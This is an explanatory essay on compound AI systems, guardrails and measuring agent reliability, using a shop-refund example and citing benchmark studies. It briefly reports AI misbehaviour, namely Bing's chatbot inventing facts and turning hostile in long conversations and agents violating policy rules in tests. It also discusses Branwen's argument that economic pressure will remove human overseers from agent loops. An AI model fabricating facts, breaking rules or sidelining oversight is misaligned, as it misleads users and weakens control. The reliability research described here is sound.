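# Specialised components, single general models and the reliability of AI guardrails

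## Models, tools, orchestrators and guardrails

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece at a time. In the simplest use, a person types a question and the model answers it. Many current products surround the model with other software that looks up records, sends messages, moves money and checks the model's output before it takes effect. Together they form a compound AI system, which does a task through several interacting parts, such as model calls, document retrieval, tools and ordinary code. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) contrasts this with a "monolithic" deployment, in which one model handles every input from start to finish.

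The reliability of such a system depends on the model and on how the parts fit together. Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, goes further and claims that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property". This claim needs evidence. Reliability here means how the system behaves in ordinary use, when customers want what they say they want. People also attack these systems deliberately, which is a separate subject with its own defences.

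### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that the kettle in order A173 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The kettle cost $60. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and a staff member must approve any refund over $100. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, uses a similar support case, but the kettle and the shop's rules are invented for this example.

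Her message first reaches the harness (some engineers say "scaffold"), the software around the model that holds the prompts, the tools, the memory handling and the control loop. The harness combines the shop's instructions, its refund policy, the customer's message and a list of tools into one long text for the model. A tool is a program that the model can request by name. Each entry in the list gives the tool's name, when to use it, and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool takes.

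The model's output is a tool call, a structured request from a model to a program:

`{"tool": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173"}}`

The tool call is only text in a format that other software can read, so nothing has happened in the shop's database yet. Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* explains that the model selects the tool and the application executes it. Here, the harness reads the request, checks the arguments against the schema and runs the query. The result shows one $60 kettle that arrived nine days ago, with no earlier refund. The harness then calls the model a second time. In the flow that OpenAI's *Function calling* documentation describes, this second request contains the tool definitions, the original message, the model's tool call and the tool's output.

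This time the model outputs a call to `issue_refund` for order A173 and $60. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the software already has. A careful shop would therefore have the harness supply the order number from the earlier step, so that the model cannot mistype it.

Unlike an order lookup, a refund moves money. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) sorts actions by how reversible they are, from read-only queries to payments, and reserves extra verification or human confirmation for the riskier ones. The harness therefore holds the refund and passes it to a guardrail, a check outside the main model that can pass, block, correct or escalate an input, an output or an action. The shop's guardrail is a few lines of code that compare the amount with the price paid, count the days since delivery and look for an earlier refund on the same order. The $60 refund on a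 nine-day-old order passes. A $600 refund would fail, and the guardrail would then block the request, cut it to $60 or send it to a member of staff, depending on how the shop wrote the check.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* explains that the company's toolkit runs guardrails alongside the agent by default and raises an exception if one is triggered. This reduces waiting and seems fine for screening a message, but a payment must be checked before it goes through. Hydari and Iqbal accordingly recommend validating actions and their arguments before execution.

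The payment system makes the refund and returns a confirmation. If the confirmation is slow and the harness resends the request, the customer could receive $120. Nowaczyk therefore recommends idempotency keys, which are labels on each request that let the receiving system detect and ignore repeats. The harness adds the confirmation to the text and calls the model again. The model writes a reply to the customer, and the harness sends it.

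An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. Others use the word more loosely. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would also fit a fair amount of older software. *Building effective agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that some customers reserve the word for fully autonomous systems while others apply it to software that follows predefined steps. An advantage of the loop definition is that anyone can check it by reading the code.

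### Why the same request can end differently

The agent may act differently when a second customer sends the same words about the same kind of order, partly because of how a model produces text.

A model builds its output from tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

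p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the developer sets. A component called the decoder then uses a pseudo-random number to draw one token according to these probabilities. The software appends that token to the text, and the model scores the tokens for the next position.

Hydari and Iqbal work this through for four possible moves in their support case, treating each move as a single token for simplicity. Their made-up scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating to a person, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request.

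| Move | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, about 64 in a hundred identical complaints would lead to a lookup and about 20 would go to a member of staff. At temperature 2, nearly eight in a hundred would be refused. The model's scores are the same in every column, and only the temperature changes.

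A different token often only rephrases a chatbot's answer, but in an agent it can change which step runs next. If one run escalates a case and another doesn't, the escalated case never reaches the lookup, any later model call starts from different text, and the two runs diverge further.

Setting the temperature to zero removes randomness from the choice of tokens. The formula would then divide by zero, so software treats this setting as a special case and always takes the highest-scoring token, a method known as greedy decoding. A model on a shared server can still produce different text for the same input, because the scores themselves shift slightly between runs.

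The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but it returns 0.1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Computing a token's score takes many additions. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds. A complaint that arrives at a busy hour may therefore get scores that differ in their last digits from those it would have got at a quieter time.

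According to Thinking Machines, users see variation because the load from other users changes the batch the server processes. The computation that turns input into scores gives identical numbers whenever the server repeats exactly the same batch. Thinking Machines contrast this with a common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order and so change the results of sums. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the type or number of graphics chips can also alter greedy output.

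*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens nearly tie, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores highest, and every later token then depends on the changed one. The difference has no effect when the best score is 2.5 and the runner-up's is 1.35. A long output involves many token choices, so it has many chances of a near tie. Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the chip add in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows it down somewhat.

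Even with perfect arithmetic, an agent's behaviour can change when someone edits the refund policy, a database times out, or the provider replaces the model with a newer version. An agent can word an apology differently each time without failing, but it shouldn't grant a refund in one run and refuse it in the next. Anyone measuring the problem therefore has to compare the agent's actions over repeated runs as well as its wording.

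### Who decides the next step

Instead of building an agent, the shop could have put a model without tools on its website. Such a model can explain the refund policy and perhaps help the customer word her complaint. It cannot access order A173 or pay her, and a person decides every next step.

The example is a single-agent system, in which one model loop does all the planning and acting, however many tools it has. The model's output determines the next step. The harness carries out that step, subject to any checks, and stops the loop when an exit condition is met, such as a reply that contains no tool call or a maximum number of turns.

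In a fixed workflow, a programmer writes the sequence of steps in code, and models carry out individual steps without choosing the path. For the refund, a model might extract the order number and the complaint from the message, code would look up the order and apply the 30-day rule, and a model would write the reply. Nothing either model outputs can cause the workflow to skip the date check. Anthropic makes the same distinction between workflows and agents, and says that workflows offer predictability on well-defined tasks while agents offer flexibility. A workflow has no branch for a request the programmer didn't foresee, such as a customer writing that the kettle was a gift and she would rather have a toaster.

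Some designs, such as routing, are borderline cases. In routing, a model classifies each message as, say, a general question, a refund request or a technical problem, and code sends it down the matching branch. The model's output selects the path, but only from a list the programmer wrote.

In a multi-agent system, several model loops exchange messages or share memory. OpenAI describes two common forms. In the first, a manager agent calls other agents as if they were tools. For example, a refund agent handles the refund and reports back, while the manager keeps the conversation and decides what to do next. In the second, one agent hands the conversation over to another. For example, a triage agent reads the complaint and transfers the customer, with the conversation so far, to an agent for orders and refunds, which makes the decisions from then on. The transfer is one-way unless the developer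 also provides a way back.

The orchestrator is the part of the system that decides which component handles each step and what information it receives. It is code in a fixed workflow and a model in the manager arrangement. In a single-agent system, the one model does this job along with everything else. If the orchestrator doesn't give a refund agent the delivery date, the agent cannot apply the 30-day rule, however capable its model. The refund agent is a specialised component, meaning a model, agent or program with one narrow job inside a larger system. The shop's date check is another.

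OpenAI recommends getting as much as possible out of one agent before adding more, and Anthropic recommends adding complexity only where it demonstrably improves results. Both base their advice on experience with customers, which is some evidence but much weaker than a controlled comparison.

### Three things called guardrails

People use the word "guardrail" for at least three things, sometimes within one document. OpenAI's guide counts guardrails among the instructions that define an agent's behaviour. Later it uses the word for filters that screen messages and for risk ratings on tools, which can make the agent pause for a check or for a person to step in. The three kinds fail in different ways, as the shop's $100 rule illustrates.

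The shop can write "do not refund more than $100 without approval" into the prompt. The model takes that sentence as input, just as it does the customer's message. The sentence changes the scores, ideally making an oversized refund less likely, but nothing in the mechanism brings that probability to zero.

The shop can also add a check outside the model, which is a guardrail in the strict sense. A rule-based guardrail applies code or policy, so the same request and the same records always get the same verdict. A model-based guardrail uses a trained classifier or a language model instead. It can handle questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether the customer's message describes damage at all, but it can make mistakes, and a language model's verdict can vary from run to run. Gravara and colleagues stress that outside checks are independent, so engineers can audit or update them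 without modifying the model that does the task.

The remaining option is to limit the system's permissions. The shop could give the agent a payment account that rejects any single refund above $100, and a lookup tool that can read orders but not change them. Nowaczyk treats such narrow permissions as a way to keep an error in the model's reasoning from causing an incident. Permissions overlap somewhat with outside checks, since a payment cap is also code that refuses actions. But a check compares a particular action with the facts of the case, whereas a permission is set before any customer writes in.

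Suppose the agent requests a $60 refund for a kettle that arrived 45 days ago. The payment cap allows it. The instruction in the prompt may or may not have prevented the request. The date check blocks it if someone wrote one and the delivery record is correct, but if the record is wrong, the same check can reject a valid refund. Permissions limit the damage a mistake can do but don't improve the agent's decision. The strict sense of "guardrail" is the one to use when measuring how many failures guardrails catch.

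The refund agent raises three questions that apply well beyond shops. The first is whether AI is moving from answering open questions towards coordinating tools whose behaviour people already know. The second is whether several specialised components do better than one general model with the same tools. The third is whether a layer of guardrails removes erratic failures, or only the failures that somebody thought of in advance. For example, the agent might handle the broken kettle correctly nine times, then refuse the tenth customer for no reason that anyone can find in her message.

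## The claimed shift from answering questions to coordinating tools

The claim that AI is moving from answering open questions to coordinating known tools combines two claims. The first is that people increasingly give AI systems tasks to complete, where they once asked for answers. The second is that engineers increasingly build systems from tools and procedures whose behaviour they already know, and rely less on the unaided output of a single model. Either could be true without the other. The online shop, for instance, could have installed a system of either design, whether to answer questions or to complete tasks.

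| | One model's open-ended output | Known tools and procedures |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers a question** | A chatbot explains refunds in general terms | Software finds the shop's policy page and a model summarises it |
| **Completes a task** | An agent writes and runs its own script to correct a batch of wrong refunds | A fixed workflow looks up the order, applies the 30-day rule and pays |

Moving from the top left to the top right changes the design, but customers still get only answers. Moving to the bottom left instead changes the use and probably makes the system harder to predict, since a script that an agent has just written has no track record. The claim about design matters more for reliability, because known parts might make a system's behaviour predictable, whereas completing tasks mainly gives a system more opportunities to do damage.

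### Drexler's services and Branwen's agents

The claim about design is older than the current products. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as one mind pursuing its own goals. Companies at the time were instead deploying translation, image recognition, speech recognition and search, which he called services. A service is a bounded behaviour, such as turning a French text into an English one. Engineers start from the behaviour they want and work out what could produce it, which is often several narrower services plus one that coordinates them.

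Drexler expected very capable systems to look like this too, because knowledge comes in loosely connected blocks. Organic chemistry has little to do with customer relations, so different people can learn them in parallel, and whoever manages a chemical plant needs only a little of each. A single opaque system that did all this work would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them. His example was a 2017 translation system by Shazeer and colleagues, in which one component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. These networks all had the same architecture and specialised during training without anyone assigning their specialities.

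That example is better evidence for specialisation than for known parts. The networks specialised in what Drexler calls "peculiar" aspects of text, which no engineer had specified. They were also pieces of one trained system, which a user would experience as a translator.

He also suggested how a system might match tasks to services. Software would represent every task and every service as a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar items lie close together. It would then compare the vector q of a new task with the vector k of each service by their cosine similarity:

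sim(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

The result is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs when the vectors have many dimensions. The task goes to the nearest service, and if no service is nearby, somebody still has to build one. In the refund agent, a language model does the matching instead. It can handle far more kinds of request, but it is a general model, and Drexler had suggested something closer to a lookup.

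Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against a different proposal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which computes a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to a person. In his terms, a "tool" calculates the best action and shows it to someone, while an "agent" calculates it and carries it out. Karnofsky's "tool" is an AI that only informs people, unlike the refund agent's tools, which are programs that a model calls.

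Branwen's first argument is economic, and it rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person accounts for a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

However large the software's speedup s becomes, the overall speedup S cannot exceed 1/h, where h is the human's share of the original time. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading program, so the program can never run more than twice as fast. If a staff member's approval took nine of the ten minutes that a refund needs, faster software could make refunds at most about 1.1 times as fast. Once the software is fast, nearly all the remaining gain comes from removing the person, and companies that do so will win business from their competitors.

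The second argument is that agents will also be better at answering questions. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and when to consult a database or another program. It can also choose just to answer, so in principle it can always match a system that only answers. Branwen adds that this requires the agent to have had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Meeting that condition is most of the problem for everyday reliability, because an agent that occasionally acts when it shouldn't is less reliable than a program that cannot act.

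Little of this counts against Drexler, who explicitly included task-focused agents among his services. The economic argument seems good, and it predicts the change in use. On design, both writers expected systems that draw on outside software and data. For coordination, Drexler emphasised structures that engineers lay out and can inspect, while Branwen emphasised a controller that learns.

### The compound systems of 2024

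In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) used examples from products to argue that the best results increasingly came from systems designed with several interacting components. They gave four reasons to expect this to continue.

Their first reason is that engineering can be cheaper than training. Suppose a model solves 30% of the problems in a coding contest, and tripling its training budget would raise this to 35%. A system that samples many solutions from the existing model and tests each one might reach 80%. If every attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is already 83% for five attempts. Repeated attempts help less in practice, because a model that fails a hard problem once will often fail it again. AlphaCode 2, a contest system from Google, generated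 up to a million candidate solutions for a problem. The method also needs some way to recognise a correct solution. Programs can be run against tests, but many ordinary questions have no similar check.

The other reasons are more practical. A model's knowledge stops at its training data, so a system has to look up anything recent. A system can also restrict each user to the files they are allowed to read. Developers can filter a model's output more easily than they can guarantee its behaviour through training. Finally, a single model has one price and one level of quality, but a code suggestion has to be cheap, while a legal opinion can cost a few dollars.

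All four reasons apply to systems that only answer questions, and several of the essay's examples are such systems. Google reported that its Gemini model scored 90.04% on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, when software sampled 32 reasoned answers and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed. With five example questions in the prompt and a single answer, it scored 83.7%. The prompting differed as well as the number of samples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sampling contributed. Zaharia and colleagues count multiple calls to a model as multiple components, so their category of compound systems is broad enough to include one general model that answers 32 times.

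Another example, Medprompt, combined the general model GPT-4 with a search for similar solved questions and up to 11 sampled solutions. It outperformed specialised medical models such as Med-PaLM, though those models used simpler prompting. Adding components helped in this case and specialising the model apparently mattered less, which counts against treating the two as one trend.

The essay's usage figures came from colleagues at Databricks, a company that sells software for building such systems. They found that 60% of applications built on language models used some form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, and that 30% used chains of several steps. The two groups can overlap, since an application can do both. The essay gives no figures for an earlier year, so these can't show a trend. A program that finds documents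 and answers from them is still answering questions, so the 60% figure is decent evidence of how applications were designed in early 2024 but almost none of what they were used for.

Later writers have relied heavily on this essay. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler asserts that compound systems "have become dominant", and his supporting note quotes the 2024 observation about state-of-the-art results. But the systems with the best results may be a small part of what companies run. Gravara and colleagues, who favour compound systems, wrote in 2026 that deploying a single model was still the prevailing approach. The disagreement may be partly about classification, since people could class a chatbot with a search button as either a single model or a compound system.

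Gravara and colleagues also tested compound systems in case studies of object detection, question answering and mathematical reasoning. The systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the accuracy of a single large model, while cutting delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. A company could sensibly adopt such a system to save time and money without believing that it makes fewer mistakes.

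### What the 2026 survey documents

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives an environment, keeps track of the state of its task, decides, acts and adapts to feedback. This definition excludes single calls to a model and fixed scripts that don't change course as observations change. A fixed refund workflow therefore completes a task without being an agent under this definition, so a history of agents leaves out some of the most predictable ways of completing tasks.

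They then use the formula A = ⟨M, H⟩ to describe how engineers build an agent. M is the model, or a set of models, and H is the harness. They divide the harness into six parts, which handle observations, context, control, actions, stored state, and verification and governance.

The formula is useful because it separates specialisation from coordination. M can be a single general model, and the result is still an agent with a lot of ordinary software around it.

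Guo and colleagues divide the history of agents into four phases, each addressing a limitation of the one before. Prompt engineering improved the wording of requests but could not supply missing information, such as a delivery date. Developers then built workflows that retrieved such information and placed it in the model's input. These workflows could still lose track of a long task or miss a failed payment, so developers turned to the harness, where software can check results, retry steps and undo them. In the latest phase, developers train some of these behaviours into the model itself.

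Guo and colleagues describe the four phases as a way of looking at the field and note that all four coexist today. They warn against reading the phases as a timeline in which tools steadily replace open-ended answers. The sequence shows where engineers have directed their efforts, but it does not measure how many systems of each kind people use.

Some of the survey's evidence concerns diminishing returns from larger models. For Llama 3.1, Meta's model family, the version with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) took 30.84 million hours of graphics-chip time to train, compared with 7.0 million for the 70-billion-parameter version. With about 4.4 times the computation, the larger model gained only 2.6 points on MMLU and 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But scores can't rise much once strong models are near the top of a test, so the tests themselves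 may partly explain the small gains. Guo and colleagues themselves say that scaling hasn't stopped working. Their more direct evidence comes from experiments that measure how well agents perform when the harness changes and the model stays fixed.

The survey illustrates the change in use with examples of products. Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, find and fix bugs across whole codebases, and Manus carries out tasks from research to data analysis. SiliconANGLE's *Why AI agents might not be right for you* (2026), a guest column, describes agents as remarkably ubiquitous, though it recommends conventional software for jobs with one right answer, such as payroll. This is reasonable evidence that giving an AI system a task has become ordinary. It doesn't establish what share of use consists of tasks, or whether people ask fewer questions than before, since a programmer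 who starts using a coding agent may still ask a chatbot about tax law.

### The general model in the middle

The main difficulty for the claim about design is that the coordinator is usually a general model. Drexler now expects this too. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he writes that generality becomes a speciality, with large models interpreting requests and directing smaller, specialised ones. He admits that his 2019 report, published before GPT-2, didn't anticipate how strong and general language models would be.

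One of his examples is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. This is a very clear case of coordinating known tools, yet the language model still chooses which to use and in what order. Even if every database returned the right record every time, two runs could reach different conclusions because the model had queried different databases.

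Drexler also makes an economic case for replacing large models with many specialists. The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with its number of parameters N multiplied by the amount of training text D. For the most efficient training, D should grow in proportion to N, so the computation C grows with the square of the model's size:

C ∝ N × D and D ∝ N, so C ∝ N²

By this estimate, the computation that trains one model of 500 billion parameters could train 100 specialist models of 50 billion, or 10,000 of 5 billion. Together, the specialists would have 10 times as many parameters as the single model in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

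Under the same assumptions, each 5-billion-parameter model would need a hundredth as much text as the large one, so 10,000 of them would need 100 times as much in total. They could share text, but then they would learn many of the same things and the advantage in capacity would shrink. Somebody would also have to decide where one speciality ends and the next begins. Drexler acknowledges the burdens of finding experts, preparing data and coordinating the models, and he blames them for the limited results so far. He also grants that training one model on everything has proved "unexpectedly powerful". He expects AI assistance to reduce the burdens of specialising. This forecast may prove right, but it is not evidence that the shift has already happened.

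Meanwhile, training is moving some coordination in the opposite direction, from readable software into the model. Guo and colleagues describe methods that train a model in an interactive environment, such as a web browser. Roughly, the model attempts many tasks, software scores the outcomes, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful sequences of actions more likely. The model can learn planning, tool use, checking and error recovery in this way. This may well make agents more capable, but engineers can't read and edit behaviour spread across billions of parameters as they can a retry rule written in code. Guo and colleagues expect the harness to keep supplying access to the environment, stored state and safety controls, while more of the short-term behaviour moves into the model.

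Tools can also be open-ended. `issue_refund` does one thing, and the shop can list everything that might go wrong with it, but a terminal runs whatever program the agent writes. Engineers know exactly how a terminal behaves, but they can predict very little from this about what the agent will do with it. Guo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which general, low-level tools are hard to use reliably, while narrow, high-level ones improve reliability but can restrict the agent too much. Coding agents are among the best examples of the change in use, but they fit the claim about design rather badly because they depend heavily on general tools.

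Mathematics also poses a problem for any claim that AI is leaving open questions behind. General models have made progress on some open research problems, for which no procedure is known. Known components can still contribute where something can be checked. In AlphaGeometry, which Zaharia and colleagues include among their compound systems, a language model proposes additions to a geometric figure, and a symbolic engine uses fixed rules to derive and check what follows. The system performed between the levels of a silver and a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rules guarantee that the deductions are valid, but the search for a proof still depends on the model's suggestions.

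The claim about use holds if it means that people now ordinarily use AI to complete tasks as well as to answer questions. The evidence doesn't show that tasks have replaced questions. The claim about design holds for fixed workflows and for much of what surrounds the model, including retrieval, databases and code that checks actions. It doesn't hold for how an agent chooses its next step, which matters most for erratic behaviour, because a general model still makes that choice.

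## What makes a failure unpredictable, and how it is measured

A general model still chooses an agent's next step, so the agent can mishandle a request that it handled correctly an hour earlier. The usual test for an agent is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. Its headline number is normally accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent completes, often after a single run of each. This hides inconsistency, because two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently from one run to the next.

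### Two agents that average 80%

Suppose the online shop tests two refund agents on ten cases and runs each case many times. Agent A always solves the same eight cases and always fails the other two. Agent B solves each case with probability 0.8. Both have an accuracy of 80%.

The shop can still use agent A. Once the staff notice that it fails on gifts and split deliveries, they can handle those orders themselves and leave the rest to the agent. They can't do this with agent B, because every case is equally likely to go wrong. Its mistakes are unpredictable failures, meaning that neither the user nor the system could have anticipated them from the task. Such failures often disappear when the same task is run again, which makes them hard to fix. An engineer who reruns one of agent B's failed cases will see it succeed four times out of five.

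Outcome consistency captures the difference. It measures how far an agent either always succeeds or always fails when it repeats the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, compute it as

C = (1/T) Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p_t is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task that always ends the same way contributes 1, and an even split contributes 0. Agent A scores 1, because the formula treats constant failure like constant success. Agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36.

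Another measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all k attempts, averaged over the tasks. For five attempts, this is 0.80 for agent A and 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, for agent B. Agent B scores higher than agent A on the similarly named pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
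| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |

A high pass@k is useful in a coding contest, but a shop can't pay a refund five times and keep the best one.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by the success rate of a single run to separate consistency from ability. This ratio is the chance that an agent that has just completed a task would complete it twice more. It is 1 for agent A and 0.64 for agent B.

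With only a few runs, an erratic agent looks more consistent than it is. Agent B solves a case in all five runs about a third of the time, and that case then looks perfectly consistent. If the runs are independent, the average score from K runs is C + (1 − C)/K, where C is the true score, so five runs would give agent B an average of about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

Repeating a task also misses some failures that users would reasonably call erratic. Suppose agent A's two bad cases both involve customers with an apostrophe in their names. The agent fails both cases every time, so it scores as perfectly consistent, but until somebody spots the apostrophe, the shop sees refunds going wrong for no apparent reason. Finding such failures requires tests that vary the input.

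Unpredictable failures matter less when a person checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They think coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because programmers review the suggestions first.

### Long chains of steps

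The multiplication behind agent B's pass^5 also applies to the steps within one run. If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a task of 100 steps only about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 69 steps, it is already more likely to fail than to succeed. The kettle refund needed only three calls to the model, and at the same rate all three would go right 97% of the time. To complete 90% of hundred-step tasks, the agent would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

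The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Suppose instead that the model misreads the refund policy in 1% of runs, gets every step of those runs wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Each step still succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole task also succeeds 99% of the time, whether it has three steps or a hundred. If errors are not independent, p has to be the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did, and p can change from step to step.

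Agents can also recover from errors, which raises the figure. An agent that enters a wrong order number will usually get an error message and can try again, and an outside check may stop a bad action before it takes effect. The 37% therefore illustrates the risk of long tasks but is a poor prediction of how any particular agent will perform.

Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long runs as an open research question. They describe one case, Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, which invented facts and turned hostile in long conversations until Microsoft limited their length. The case is consistent with small errors building up, but we can't use it to estimate p or to show that errors are independent.

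### Four dimensions and twelve measures

In traditional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain why this definition is hard to apply to agents. People disagree about what counts as a failure, for instance when an agent reaches the right result in an unsafe way, and nobody can list in advance the requests and websites an agent will encounter. They therefore chose four concerns that recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with twelve scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

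| Dimension | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same types of action equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | Whether runs use similar amounts of money, time and computation |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal |
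| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to the originals |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the outcome on each task |
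| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Each robustness measure divides accuracy under the changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

To measure calibration, the researchers sort tasks into bands by the agent's stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its success rate. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives about 0.5. If agent B always reported 80% confidence, its calibration would be perfect, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which refunds to recheck.

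The Brier score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Agent B, which always reports 80%, would score 0.84. Even agent B could do better by reporting high confidence after its good runs and low confidence after its bad ones, because a run can contain signs of trouble that the task itself did not.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide the disasters caused by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, supports this choice by reporting that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic.

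### How Rabanser and colleagues ran the tests

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and used parts of two benchmarks. The first was the GAIA validation set, which has 165 questions with short correct answers. An agent may need to browse the web, read files or run code to answer them. The second was the set of airline tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or pays refunds. Software then compares the final database with the correct one.

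The evaluation used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys required the agent to make cancellations that the airline's policy did not allow. An agent that followed the policy would have failed such a task every time, and so received a perfect consistency score.

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allow it. They used GPT-4o to write five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. To test robustness to faults, they used software to introduce problems into 20% of tool calls, mostly timeouts, server errors and usage limits. To test robustness to a changed environment, the software altered details such as the names of data fields, or wrote 14:00:00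 as 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the records of the runs for rule violations, such as a refund larger than the customer's payment.

### Accuracy rose faster than consistency

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. On the team's results site, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reliability score can vary much less. Most agents score near the top for robustness, and a weak agent gets credit for consistency by failing every time, so the separate measures are more informative than the overall score.

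Three models illustrate the changes: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 (without extended reasoning) and GPT-5.5. The figures come from Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench*, and from its *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
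| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| **τ-bench** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |

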